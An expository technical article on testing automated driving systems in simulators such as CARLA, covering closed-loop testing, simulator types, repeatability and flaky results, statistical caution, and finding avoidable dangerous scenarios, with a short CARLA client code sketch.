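# Testing autonomous driving in simulators: safety-critical scenarios, runtime enforcers and what the results show

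## What is tested when a car drives in a simulator

An automated driving system (ADS) is the software and hardware that drive a vehicle in place of a person. Developers test these systems on public roads and closed tracks, but much of the testing happens in driving simulators, where the system drives a virtual car through virtual traffic. The simulator models the streets, the weather and the other road users. It computes what the car's sensors would detect, moves the car according to the system's commands, and logs any collision. Engineers call the car that the system drives the ego vehicle, to distinguish it from the other cars.

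The main advantage of testing in a simulator is that nobody gets hurt. A driving system has to cope with a child running into the road, and no one can responsibly test that with a real child and a moving car. Engineers can simulate it as often as they like. It is harder to tell how far the result applies to a real street, and that depends on what exactly was tested.

### The parts of a driving system

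Driving systems commonly do five jobs. Sensing collects raw data from cameras, radar, satellite positioning and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Perception identifies objects and road structure in the data, such as pedestrians and lane markings. Localisation estimates where the car is and how it is moving. Planning picks a path or a manoeuvre, and control converts it into steering, braking and acceleration. In a modular system, separate components do these jobs and pass their results to later components. An end-to-end driving model is a learned model that replaces some or all of these components and maps sensor input directly to a planned path or to controls.

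CARLA (Car Learning to Act) is the open-source simulator that researchers use most. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *CARLA* with two small towns, which had 2.9 and 1.4 kilometres of drivable road, and tested three driving systems in them. The first was modular. A neural network sorted the pixels of the camera image into five classes, such as road, lane marking and moving object. A rule-based planner then chose among five states (follow the road, turn left, turn right, cross the intersection, stop for a hazard), and a conventional controller steered the car along the resulting waypoints at a target speed of 20 km/h.

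The other two were end-to-end. The first was trained to imitate about 14 hours of human driving. It took in a camera image and a command such as "turn left at the next intersection" and output controls. The second learned by trial and error over 10 million simulated steps. It was rewarded for speed and progress and penalized for collisions and for straying onto the pavement or into the opposite lane.

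The system's architecture affects how much a tester can find out after a crash. With a modular system, an engineer can check whether the perception module missed a pedestrian, or whether the planner had the pedestrian's position but still kept the car moving. An end-to-end model may have no intermediate results to inspect, so the tester has to judge the driving as a whole.

Testers can also leave parts of the driving system out of a test, and sometimes they barely mention it. A simulator stores the exact position of every car and pedestrian, and CARLA gives the driving software access to these positions. This is privileged information, because a real car would have to sense it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) notes in its safety standard ISO 21448 that a complete and true picture of a traffic scene exists only in simulation, while a car on the road works from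 an incomplete and possibly wrong one. If a system receives a pedestrian's true coordinates, passing a crossing test does not show whether its cameras would have detected the pedestrian.

Tests of complete systems are in fact a minority, at least in one part of the literature. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, sorted 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the difference between simulated and real tests. Only 37 put a full driving system under test, 29 of them using modular systems and 8 end-to-end ones. Another 40 tested camera perception and 36 low-level control such as lane keeping or emergency braking. In 89 studies there was no driving function under test at all, often because the researchers were examining the simulation or the test rig itself. (CARLA's lead shows up in the same count: 45 studies named it, against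 16 each for the next two platforms, Unity and IPG CarMaker.)

### One time step, and the loop it closes

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 km/h and a pedestrian steps off the kerb ahead. The simulator renders an image of the street from the car's camera position. The driving system receives that image and simpler readings, such as the car's speed, and returns an action. In CARLA's original design, the action consists of three numbers for steering, throttle and brake. The simulator applies the action to a physical model of the car, moves the pedestrian and everyone else forward by the same time step, checks for collisions and renders the next image. At ten steps per second, the car covers about 56 centimetres between images.

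The same step in symbols, with sₜ for the state of the simulated world at step t, oₜ for what the sensors deliver and aₜ for the action:

oₜ = h(sₜ),  aₜ = π(oₜ),  sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

Here h is the simulator's model of the sensors, f is its model of how cars and people move, and π is the driving system. (The notation leaves out that a real π also uses information from earlier steps and follows a route.) Only π will go into a car. The other two functions approximate the world, in some places roughly. In the 2017 version of CARLA, for example, pedestrians wandered around town guided by a map that favoured pavements and marked crossings. If a car hit a pedestrian, the simulator deleted them and put a new one somewhere else.

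This is a closed-loop test because the action aₜ affects the next state, and through it the next observation. In an open-loop test, the observations come from a fixed recording, which the system's output cannot change. Testers compare the output at each moment with what the human driver did or with the labelled positions of objects.

The distinction between open-loop and closed-loop tests matters because driving errors accumulate. Suppose a system drifts three centimetres too far to the left at each step. In an open-loop test, each error looks tiny because the next recorded image still shows the road from the middle of the lane, where the human driver kept the car. In a closed-loop test at ten steps per second, the car is 60 centimetres off after two seconds. The system then has to recover from a position that a careful human driver would rarely have recorded.

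Conversely, a closed-loop system may correct an early mistake that would have counted against it in a recording. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite several studies in which different inputs could cause failures in open-loop and closed-loop tests. Open-loop testing gives weak evidence about whether a car would have stayed on the road, but it is still useful for perception, because a recording can contain real sensor data, including the glare and dirt that a simulator has to imitate.

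A closed loop can also include physical equipment:

- In software-in-the-loop testing, the driving software interacts with a simulated environment.
- In hardware-in-the-loop testing, physical hardware, such as the car's electronic control unit, runs on simulated inputs.
- In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real vehicle drives while part or all of its surroundings are virtual.

These labels are loose, since two vehicle-in-the-loop set-ups can differ in whether the sensors, the traffic or the road are real. Companies choose among them according to what they need to find out. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed one practitioner at each of nine companies, and eight described in-the-loop testing of this kind. One of them explained that software simulation can be enough for some functional behaviour but will not expose hardware failures or delays. The sample is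 small, and seven of the nine were contacts of the research team, but this point does not depend on the interviews, because a test that leaves out a physical component cannot reveal a delay in it.

### Scenarios, dangerous ones and the system's home ground

The events on the virtual street follow a scenario, which describes a sequence of road situations, the actors, their behaviour and the ego vehicle's task. ISO 34501, a vocabulary for test scenarios (ISO, 2022), defines a scenario as a sequence of scenes that usually includes the ego vehicle and its interactions while it drives. A scene is a snapshot of everything present and how it relates to everything else. The definition in ISO 21448 puts more emphasis on how actions and events connect the scenes in time, and it adds goals and values. For example, a goal could be to stay between the lane markings, and a value could be to put a pedestrian's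 safety ahead of preventing damage to property. ISO states that it intends the same meaning in both standards.

In ISO 34501's worked example, the ego vehicle approaches a pedestrian at a set speed. The first trigger is the pedestrian starting to cross, and the vehicle is expected to slow down and stop until the pedestrian has finished crossing. The pedestrian's arrival on the far side can serve as a second trigger for whatever happens next. For a test, engineers may add success criteria and checks for errors, since a simulated drive without any such criterion has no pass or fail result.

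A scenario is safety-critical if a collision happens, nearly happens, or is avoided only by a hard manoeuvre. This definition is based on the outcome, so whether a scenario qualifies depends on the driving system. A pedestrian crossing the road may be safety-critical for a system that brakes late and uneventful for one that slowed down early. ISO 34502, a framework for scenario-based safety evaluation (ISO, 2022), instead defines a critical scenario as one that contains at least one risk factor, meaning a condition that makes harm more probable or more severe. Under this definition, a wet road could make a scenario critical even if every car gets through without trouble. Two studies that each report a number of "critical" scenarios may therefore have counted different things.

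A scenario doesn't have to look dangerous to a human. ISO 21448 covers hazards that come from the limits of a system's design rather than from a fault. One of its examples is an automatic emergency brake that mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes on an open motorway. A person watching would have seen no hazard before the car braked. Test designers who think only of children running into the road and trucks swerving will miss cases like this.

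The relevant scenarios depend on the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the developers designed the system. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) gives the definition from SAE, the engineering society whose scale of automation levels the industry uses, and mentions restrictions of geography, environment and time of day. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, which writes standards for automotive testing, gives the examples of a low-speed shuttle, whose domain may be fixed urban routes with pedestrians and cyclists, and a motorway system, whose domain may be a four-lane divided road in dry weather only.

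On SAE's scale of Level 0 to Level 5, only Level 5 systems have an unlimited domain. ISO reserves the term ADS for Levels 3 to 5, at which the system does all the driving, but researchers often use it for simpler driver assistance too. If a system designed for motorways fails to stop for a cyclist on a rainy village street, it has failed outside its domain. The test might still be worth running, to see what happens if the car ends up there.

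### Why the dangerous situations go into the simulator

Recordings of everyday traffic contain so few safety-critical events that developers struggle to collect them, let alone test against them. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use the phrase "curse of rarity" for this problem in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Showing by road driving alone that a system kills no more people than human drivers do would take hundreds of millions of kilometres, and a software change can require new evidence. In a simulator, engineers can skip the uneventful hours and start a test, for example, two seconds before a child appears in front of the car. They can also run many tests at once on different computers.

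Road tests are also risky, because a test that aims to find failures exposes other road users to those failures when it succeeds. Test tracks with dummies avoid this risk in some situations, but each run takes time and staff and may destroy the car.

A less obvious reason to use a simulator is that engineers can repeat a test. When something goes wrong on a road, the light, traffic and timing change a moment later. One tester told Song and colleagues about critical failures that occur only occasionally and that the tester's company struggles to reproduce under identical conditions. In a simulator, an engineer can reset the scene, change one thing, such as the pedestrian's speed or the version of the driving software, and run it again. Repeated runs of the same scenario still sometimes produce different results, so making tests repeatable takes some work.

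### What a pass is a pass of

Some teams add a runtime enforcer, a component that checks the driving system's proposed actions while the car is moving and changes those that break a rule, for example by braking when the gap to the car ahead gets too short. A simulated test then evaluates the driving system and the enforcer together, so a clean run may be due to the enforcer.

If a car, with or without an enforcer, stops for the pedestrian in all of a thousand simulated runs, the result applies to π combined with a particular h and f, in the notation above, and judged by a particular criterion. Changing the criterion alone can change what the result means. In the 2017 experiments, Dosovitskiy and colleagues counted a drive as successful if the car reached its destination within a time limit, even if it ignored speed limits and traffic lights. That criterion was reasonable for comparing three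 ways of building a driver, but meeting it does not show that a car would pass a driving test.

On a real street, the camera lens may be dirty, the brakes may respond a little late and a pedestrian may hesitate halfway across. How much a passed simulated test shows about driving on the road depends on how closely the simulator matches such conditions. A simulator that is easier than reality can give developers confidence in a car that will fail, while one that is harsher or just odd can lead them to spend time repairing faults that no real car would have shown.

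## Choosing a simulator and setting up a repeatable test

Simulators differ most in how they create the virtual street. Programmers and artists can build it in a game engine, software can reconstruct it from a recorded drive, or a learned model can generate it as the simulated car moves. Each method gives the tester different controls and produces different errors, so the choice depends on which part of the driving system is being tested.

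### Three ways to make a street

CARLA runs on Unreal Engine, a 3D game engine, and gives the tester close control over the scene. For example, the tester can have a pedestrian start from an exact spot behind a parked van, at dusk, in heavy rain. Other road users can also respond to the ego vehicle, because the simulator computes their movements as the test runs.

The weak point of simulated worlds is realism. Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) point out in *CriticalScenes* that these worlds differ from real driving data in how they look and how traffic behaves. A camera system trained on real photographs may miss a rendered pedestrian it would have recognised on a real street, or detect one too easily because the virtual street is less cluttered. Researchers often avoid this mismatch by testing models trained on CARLA's images, but those models may never have been trained on images of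 real roads.

Reconstruction starts with a car that has cameras, and often lidar, driving down a real street once. Software then fits a 3D model to the recording. One common method, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as a very large number of small, coloured, semi-transparent blobs and adjusts them until the rendered images match the recorded ones. The simulator can then render the street from viewpoints that weren't recorded. This allows closed-loop testing, because the driving system can leave the recorded path and still get an image.

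AlpaSim is an open-source simulator from NVIDIA that *Instant NuRec* (2026) dates to October 2025. According to *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), its small core program sends requests to separate services for rendering the camera images, running the driving system and handling the physics. The renderer is usually NuRec, NVIDIA's reconstruction software.

The NavSafe-∞ benchmark also puts the driving system into photorealistic scenes. It has 280 safety-relevant scenarios in 28 categories, all derived from real driving logs, according to *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026).

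Reconstructed scenes look best near the recorded path. If no camera recorded the far side of a parked van, the software has to infer what is there. When Theocharous and colleagues moved reconstructed cars onto collision courses, some new positions exposed incomplete geometry, missing patches of image and malformed cars. The team rejected cars that the recording had not covered from the necessary angles, ran an image-repair model over the rest and removed the remaining bad cases by eye. They started with 53 scenes and kept 188 scenarios.

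In the AlpaSim challenge track used by *Lao Siji* (2026), the other road users replay their recorded movements and do not react to the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the car behind will not slow down and may hit it. Counting that collision as a failure would blame the driving system for a limitation of the simulator.

A simulator can produce realistic images but inaccurate physics. *Neuro NCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulator that renders only camera images and moves the car with a simplified bicycle model, which treats each axle as a single wheel. A hard swerve on a wet road could look convincing in such a simulator but follow the wrong path.

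The third kind of simulator uses a world model, a neural network that predicts the next sensor readings from past readings and the car's movements. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, announced the Waymo World Model in February 2026. It generates camera images and lidar readings, and engineers can influence the scene with text prompts, driving inputs or a changed road layout. Academic examples include *DriveArena* (2025) and *Gen-NCAP*, which was inspired by the crash-avoidance tests of Euro NCAP, Europe's consumer car-safety rating programme.

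World models are attractive because they can produce situations that no one has recorded or modelled by hand, but they are harder to control. Theocharous and colleagues note that it is still hard to get generative models to fix the geometry and timing of individual road users, keep several camera views consistent, and avoid hallucinations. For example, a pedestrian might walk behind a van and never reappear. If the generator keeps no separate record of where everything is, it may even be hard to tell whether a collision took place.

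Some simulators now mix the three methods. In the OmniDreams work, NVIDIA replaced AlpaSim's renderer with a world model and left the other services in place, but had to adapt AlpaSim's loop because video models produce frames in chunks. Users can also replay NVIDIA's reconstructed scenes in CARLA 0.9.16, as Radiance Fields reports in *CARLA Adds NuRec Support with V0.9.16*.

The table gives a rough guide to what suits which test.

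| Simulator | Perception | Planning | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game engine | Exact labels, but artificial images | Best choice: exact timing and traffic that can react | Good for long routes, if the system copes with rendered images |
| Reconstructed scene | Best choice near the recorded path | Limited where traffic only replays | Best choice for camera-based systems in short situations |
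| Generated world | Useful for rare weather and odd objects | Weak, because timing and geometry are hard to fix | Useful for finding surprises, which need confirming elsewhere |

For a test of planning alone, the images may not matter at all, since the tester can feed the planner privileged information instead.

Even a well-chosen simulator can affect whether driving software passes a test. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reviews cases in which the same software passed a test in one simulator and failed it in another. It proposes running tests in several simulators and treating each as a black box. Agreement between them is reassuring, though two simulators can share the same flaw.

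### A CARLA test from start to finish

To simulate a pedestrian stepping off the kerb in front of a car travelling at 20 km/h in CARLA, the tester starts two programs, a server and a client. The server holds the virtual world, computes the physics and renders the images. The client is the tester's own program, usually written in Python, and connects to the server through a network address and port. It uses an object called the world to add actors, change the weather and read the current state. Several clients can connect at once, so one can run the driving system while another manages the traffic.

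The client first loads a map. Testers can use CARLA's own maps, called towns, or build their own from road descriptions in ASAM's OpenDRIVE format. The client then places the ego vehicle at the start of its route and attaches the sensors, which have to match the setup the driving system was designed for. TransFuser++, an end-to-end driving model that many researchers use, takes input from a front camera, a lidar and a speedometer. If the tester mounts the camera half a metre too low, the model may drive badly for a reason unrelated to the pedestrian.

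CARLA's Traffic Manager module steers the background vehicles. When the client asks for forty cars, some may fail to appear, for example because another car already occupies the spot. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) points out that CARLA does not record how many vehicles and pedestrians it placed. The client should therefore count them itself, because otherwise two runs with the same settings may have different traffic without anyone noticing.

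The tester can program the pedestrian's behaviour directly or use ScenarioRunner, a CARLA tool that runs scenarios written in Python or in OpenSCENARIO, ASAM's file format for describing what road users do and when. A scenario file might say that the pedestrian starts walking at 1.4 metres per second once the ego vehicle is 15 metres away, a distance the vehicle covers in about 2.7 seconds at 20 km/h. A distance trigger is usually better than a time trigger, because if the pedestrian always starts at second 12, a driving system that set off slowly will reach the crossing after the pedestrian has left it.

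The client then needs an agent, CARLA's term for the software that drives a vehicle. CARLA does not come with a ready-made driving system, so the tester has to connect one. The agent's control action covers steering, throttle, brake, handbrake, reverse and gears. The client passes this action to the car by calling `apply_control`, and a runtime enforcer can run just before that call.

Stripped of the code that places the actors, the client looks roughly like this:

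```
client = carla.Client("localhost", 2000)
world = client.load_world("Town03")

settings = world.get_settings()
settings.synchronous_mode = True
settings.fixed_delta_seconds = 0.05
world.apply_settings(settings)

traffic = client.get_trafficmanager(8000)
traffic.set_synchronous_mode(True)
traffic.set_random_device_seed(7)

# place the ego vehicle, sensors, traffic and pedestrian

for step in range(600):
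    world.tick()
    action = agent.get_action()
    ego.apply_control(action)
```

Each `tick` moves the world forward by 0.05 seconds, so 600 steps make a test of 30 seconds.

The last part is a log that should record, for every step, the simulated time, the positions and speeds of all actors, the agent's action and any collision. The real time the agent took to answer is also worth recording. The tester should also save the versions of CARLA and the driving software, the random seed and the number of actors that appeared. Without these details, a colleague who later gets a different result will have little chance of finding out why.

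### How the CARLA version limits the choice

In April 2026, version 0.9.16, from September 2025, was at the top of CARLA's release list. Version 0.10.0 came out earlier, in December 2024, despite its higher number. It belongs to a separate line that uses Unreal Engine 5.5, while versions up to 0.9.16 use Unreal Engine 4.

Besides the graphics, that move changed the physics engine, according to CARLA's release notes for *release 0.10.0* (2024). The version also has 13 remodelled vehicles and a rebuilt Town 10 with potholes and speed bumps. These changes can break existing scenarios. Because Town 10 had a new road layout, CARLA had to provide modified examples for Scenic, a language for describing random variations of a scenario. The 0.9 line has also kept gaining features. CARLA's announcement of version 0.9.16 (2025) includes left-hand traffic, which matters to anyone testing for British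 or Japanese roads.

Most researchers use the version of CARLA that their benchmark requires. The CARLA Leaderboard is a public competition with fixed routes and its own code for running agents. Its first edition uses CARLA 0.9.10. Leaderboard 2.0 and Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 short routes that each contain one dangerous event, run on 0.9.15. Bench2Drive's routes are spread over twelve towns, so a tester cannot simply move it to version 0.10.0, which has one rebuilt town. Even if an agent runs in a newer version, the lighting or the way the car brakes may differ from training, so the upgrade itself may cause a crash.

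The Leaderboard code also makes it difficult to set up a specific scene. It controls the traffic, the sensors and the progress of time, and it lets testers set how many other road users there are but not where each one starts. That is fine for a competition, but someone who wants to place one pedestrian behind one van has to rewrite part of the code first.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and Tonella (2025) built *PCLA* to avoid this work. It attaches trained agents from the Leaderboard competition to any vehicle in the tester's own CARLA world. The tester supplies an agent's name, a route, the vehicle and the client, and PCLA adds the right sensors and converts the route. The tester then calls `get_action` whenever the agent should respond. PCLA returns the action without applying it, so the tester can inspect or change it first. At publication, PCLA had nine agents, some with several sets of trained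 weights, and ran with CARLA 0.9.15.

Cheng, Briand and Zhou (2026) go further with *Drivora*, which also automates the search for dangerous scenarios. It comes with 12 driving systems and five search methods. A scenario is a list of basic settings, such as the path and start time of each road user, the weather and the timing of the traffic lights. Drivora changes some of these settings, runs the new scenarios, checks them for failures such as collisions and keeps the promising ones for the next round. In one case it found a driving system that stopped for a long time because it had mistaken a speed-limit sign for a stop sign. (Drivora calls its scenario template OpenScenario, but this is its own format and not ASAM's OpenSCENARIO.)

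PCLA runs older agents on a newer version of CARLA, whereas Drivora's installation script sets up the version that each driving system was made for. Drivora's approach is less likely to put a driving system at a disadvantage, but if two systems need different versions, comparing them also means comparing two versions of the simulator.

### Time that waits for the driver

The code above switches on synchronous mode, in which the server computes one step and then waits for the client's signal to continue. No simulated time passes while the client collects the sensor data, the agent computes an action and the client applies it. In asynchronous mode the server keeps running, and the agent's action takes effect whenever it arrives.

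Detailed simulators are slow. In *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables*, CARLA needed more than a second of real time for each simulated second, and a scenario took about 13 minutes on average. Testers therefore have good reason to prefer synchronous mode, in which the simulation waits for the agent at each step. Otherwise, a busy test computer would make the agent drive worse than it would on its own hardware. The client must still make sure every sensor has delivered its data for the current step, or the agent may combine a new speed with an old image.

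The drawback of synchronous mode is that it hides how long the driving system takes to react. The simulation pauses until the system responds, so a system that needs two seconds to react to a pedestrian gets the same result as one that needs 20 milliseconds. On a real street, a car moving at 20 km/h would travel about 11 metres in those two seconds before it began to brake.

Response times differ widely between driving systems. *Lao Siji* reports a median of 42 milliseconds per frame on one graphics card, well within the 100 milliseconds between steps in its AlpaSim tests. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that consults a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, when the normal driving model has no acceptable plan. These consultations take seconds. They happen only occasionally, and the car may already be braking by then, but a test that pauses the simulation while the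 system computes cannot show whether the delay would have mattered.

A tester can put the delay back without losing the advantages of synchronous mode. If the system takes 0.3 seconds to respond on the computer that will go into the car, the client can hold each action for six steps of 0.05 seconds before applying it. The tester has to measure the response time on the car's computer, because a powerful server in a data centre may be several times faster. A fixed delay leaves out the occasional very slow response, so drawing the delays from measured response times is better if the team has them.

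### When the same test passes and fails

A simulator test can be flaky, the software engineering term for a test that the same software can pass and then fail with nothing changed. This can happen even with a fixed time step and the same starting conditions.

In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) studied how much of this comes from the simulator alone. They staged six situations at a T-junction in CARLA 0.9.6, running in synchronous mode. The cars and pedestrians followed fixed paths, with no driving system involved. The team ran each situation 1,000 times and compared positions.

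When two cars passed each other without touching, the largest standard deviation in position was 3 centimetres. When a car hit a pedestrian, the largest deviation rose to 59 centimetres. Tests with only pedestrians showed practically no deviation. The team considered 1 centimetre acceptable for their purposes, and they could stay within that limit if they ended each test at the moment of collision and kept the computer's load at or below about 75%.

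In an early trial in the same project, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three were off by around 10 centimetres or more. At that rate, someone who repeats a test 100 times has about a three-in-four chance of seeing no such deviation.

The CARLA developers have worked on repeatability since then. Version 0.9.11 added a deterministic Traffic Manager, and CVC, a research centre involved in CARLA's development, announced full physics determinism in synchronous mode for version 0.9.12 in *New version of CARLA released* (2021). Complete tests still vary in later versions, however. For *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran TransFuser++ ten times on each of Bench2Drive's 220 scenarios in CARLA 0.9.15, and the results differed between runs in 96 scenarios (43.6%).

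The share of scenarios that switch between pass and fail is probably lower than that figure, because the researchers called a scenario flaky if the number of violations of any rule changed. A scenario in which the car hits one vehicle in the first run and two in the second counts as flaky, although the car failed both times. The most variable rule was the one against driving much slower than the surrounding traffic, and breaking it is less alarming than a crash. But the second most variable was collisions with other vehicles, which most safety tests are about. The researchers say a known fault in CARLA 0.9.15's collision detection may have contributed.

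The same group had found a similar problem in an older version, CARLA 0.9.10.1. In *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) ran 128 scenarios ten times each, and 31.3% of them gave varying results. One scenario, in which the ego vehicle met a red car at a four-way stop, had four different endings: the ego vehicle drove through safely, hit the red car, got stuck in a deadlock, or got stuck and then hit both the red car and a motorcyclist. The two percentages do not show that CARLA got worse, because the scenarios were different and Bench2Drive puts a dangerous event in every short route.

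MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, did much better in the newer study, with 3 flaky scenarios in 1,000. Some of that may be due to the test rather than the simulator, because MetaDrive's scenarios had no pedestrians or cyclists, and a small neural network drove using simple distance readings.

A simulator can give different results from the same input because game engines split their work among many threads, and the order in which these finish can change from run to run. Rounding makes the order matter, since a computer may get a slightly different sum when it adds the same numbers in a different order. Osikowicz and colleagues therefore list rounding among the likely causes. Chance and colleagues argue that rounding alone is harmless, because the same calculation in the same order always gives the same error. A tiny difference in one car's position can decide whether it merges ahead of the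 ego vehicle or behind it.

In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, two runs of the same scenario differed within the first three sets of sensor readings, which suggests a problem with how the simulator sets up the scene. But the first difference may not be the one that caused a crash, since all 220 scenarios varied between runs and 124 of them still produced the same violations every time.

The driving system can also add variation, particularly when the simulation runs in real time. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. In one scenario, Apollo avoided a collision in 16 of 20 runs. Of 6,158 scenarios, 187 had collision results that changed on repetition. Apollo's planner always gave the same output for the same input, but its modules run separately and exchange messages, so the planner did not always receive the same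 messages at the same moment. The researchers recorded the messages, worked out what the planner had received at each moment and replayed those inputs. The replays reproduced the faulty decisions behind 658 collisions. This helps an engineer repair the planner, though it is only an open-loop test.

Other studies report flakiness rates from a few per cent upwards. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found 1% to 5% of its tests to be flaky, depending on how a failure was defined, and discarded them. Discarding them was reasonable for building a clean dataset but would be a mistake in a safety test, because a scenario that sometimes ends in a crash is the kind the tester is looking for.

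### Seeds, repeats and a test that fails twice in ten

A random seed is a number that determines a program's random choices. With seed 7, the Traffic Manager should pick the same cars and the same turns every time. The tester has to seed every part of the test that uses randomness, including the traffic, the pedestrians and the driving software. Seeds don't control the order in which threads finish, so runs can still vary somewhat.

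Repeating a test ten times with the same seed shows how much the result varies when nothing is supposed to change. Changing the seed for each of the ten runs shows how the system copes with different traffic, though the results also include the simulator's own variation.

In a hypothetical example based on the earlier pedestrian test, the team runs the test ten times with the same seed, and the car hits the pedestrian in two runs. The logs show that it stopped 40 centimetres short in the other eight. In the two collisions, a van in the background traffic stood slightly further forward and hid the pedestrian for 0.1 seconds longer. At 20 km/h the car covers 56 centimetres in that time, which exceeds the 40-centimetre margin.

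The two failures show that the car passes this test only narrowly, and a real van could easily stand a little further forward too. The team should report two failures in ten runs together with the stopping distances, because reporting only the majority verdict, a pass, would hide the narrow margin, which is their most useful finding.

Ten runs still give only a rough failure rate. If the runs are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a true rate of 20%, one run passes 80% of the time, three runs all pass about half the time, and ten runs all pass about one time in nine. If two of the ten runs fail, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 3% to 56%.

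Now suppose the old braking software failed two of its ten runs, and the engineers' new version passes all ten. The improvement could be chance. If the change had made no difference and two of the twenty runs were going to fail anyway, both failures would occur in the old version's ten runs about 24% of the time. The team needs more runs, or a finer measure such as stopping distance, before it can conclude that the new software is better.

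The same caution applies to published comparisons. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* reports that a new method raised a driving model's success rate on NavSafe-∞ from 29.40% to 31.07%, a gain of fewer than five scenarios out of 280. That gain could be noise if the score varies by as much between identical runs. Repeating the evaluation helps. *AutoAgent0* averages its NavSafe-∞ results over three seeds, but three is too few to judge a difference this small with much confidence.

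Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking a simulator before the main experiment with at least 30 scenarios and 10 runs of each. This takes 25 hours at five minutes per run, or 65 hours at the 13 minutes per scenario mentioned earlier. Automated searches for dangerous scenarios use the result of one test to choose the next, and Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) found in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that unstable results can distort these searches. A team may therefore want to rerun at least the scenarios that the search is about to build on.

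Running many simulations in parallel saves time, but it can fully load the computer, which may make results less repeatable. Cheng and colleagues found that the number of scenarios Drivora completed grew almost in proportion to the number of simulations it ran in parallel. Chance and colleagues found that on a fully loaded computer, cars in CARLA 0.9.6 took different paths when the same scenario was repeated. A team can check for this on its own machines by running one scenario a few dozen times on an idle computer and again on a busy one. If the results differ, it should run fewer simulations at once.

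## Finding scenarios that are dangerous but avoidable

A repeatable test is only worth running if its scenario could reveal something. A pedestrian stepping off the kerb is an obvious choice, but a driving system that stops for the pedestrian may still fail in situations nobody on the team thought of. Researchers therefore put a lot of work into finding scenarios, and many now use programs to search for them. These programs produce crashes easily, but it is harder to find crashes that a competent driver would have avoided. Those are the crashes that point to a fault in the driving system.

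### Where scenarios come from

Engineers can look for dangerous scenarios through a hazard analysis, in which they go through the system's functions, ask how each could fail (for example, the camera misses a pedestrian against low sun) and work out when that would hurt someone. Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi note in *Synthetic vs. Real* that EU rules for approving automated vehicles also require manufacturers to test critical situations seen in traffic and ones they could reasonably foresee. Both approaches depend on foresight, and they tend to produce descriptions such as "a parked van hides a pedestrian", without the distances and speeds that determine whether a test is trivial, hard or impossible.

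Crash reports show what has gone wrong. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, sorted crashes into 37 types by what happened just before them, and benchmark designers often take their scenarios from this list. But most reports concern human drivers, who get tired and look at their phones, while driving systems fail for other reasons. Reports also rarely give each car's speed and position from moment to moment, and near misses usually go unreported.

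Traffic recordings capture exact movements and real behaviour but very few dangerous situations, so researchers often take an ordinary scene and change what one road user does. For the scenario generator *SaFeR*, Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026) started from 2,000 recorded scenes in which another road user was already interacting with the ego vehicle.

Experts can also write scenarios by hand, which gives them full control but doesn't prevent odd choices. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) examined the code for the ten scenario types of the first CARLA Leaderboard. In one type, meant to test overtaking a slow vehicle, a car drives at up to 55 m/s (198 km/h). In another, a cyclist crosses the road at 36 km/h.

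An automatic search can try thousands of combinations that no expert would write down, but it can only vary what its designers let it vary. If the scenario template has no cyclists, the search will never find a problem with cyclists. A search also produces the scenarios that score highest, even if they aren't what the tester wanted. In practice, teams combine the sources by taking the template from a crash type or an expert and using a search to fill in the numbers.

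### One cut-in that braking can solve and one it can't

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and a car moving at 12 m/s cuts in 15 metres ahead. The gap is closing at 8 m/s. Time to collision (TTC) is the gap divided by the closing speed, so here it is 15 / 8, or about 1.9 seconds.

If the system needs 0.5 seconds before the brakes take effect, the gap shrinks by 4 metres in that time and 11 metres remain. Within those 11 metres, the ego vehicle has to lose the whole 8 m/s difference in speed. With Δv for the closing speed, g for the initial gap and t for the delay, the braking it needs is:

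a = Δv² / (2(g − Δv·t)) = 64 / 22 ≈ 2.9 m/s²

The passengers would notice braking like this, but any car can do it. A crash here would be the system's fault.

Now let the same car cut in only 6 metres ahead. TTC is 0.75 seconds. After the delay, 2 metres are left, and the formula gives 64 / 4 = 16 m/s². An ordinary car on a dry road manages perhaps 8 to 10. Steering doesn't help either, since in the quarter of a second before impact a car accelerating sideways at 5 m/s² would move only about 16 centimetres. A crash in this case says nothing against the system. (The tester can still look at how hard the impact was. Braking at 8 m/s² would reduce the closing speed from 8 to about 5.7 m/s, so a system that didn't brake at all would still have something to answer for.)

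With a braking limit of 8 m/s², the car needs a gap of at least 8 metres to avoid a crash when another vehicle cuts in. A good search should aim for gaps just above that, because a cut-in at 9 metres is demanding but avoidable, whereas a crash is guaranteed at 7 metres.

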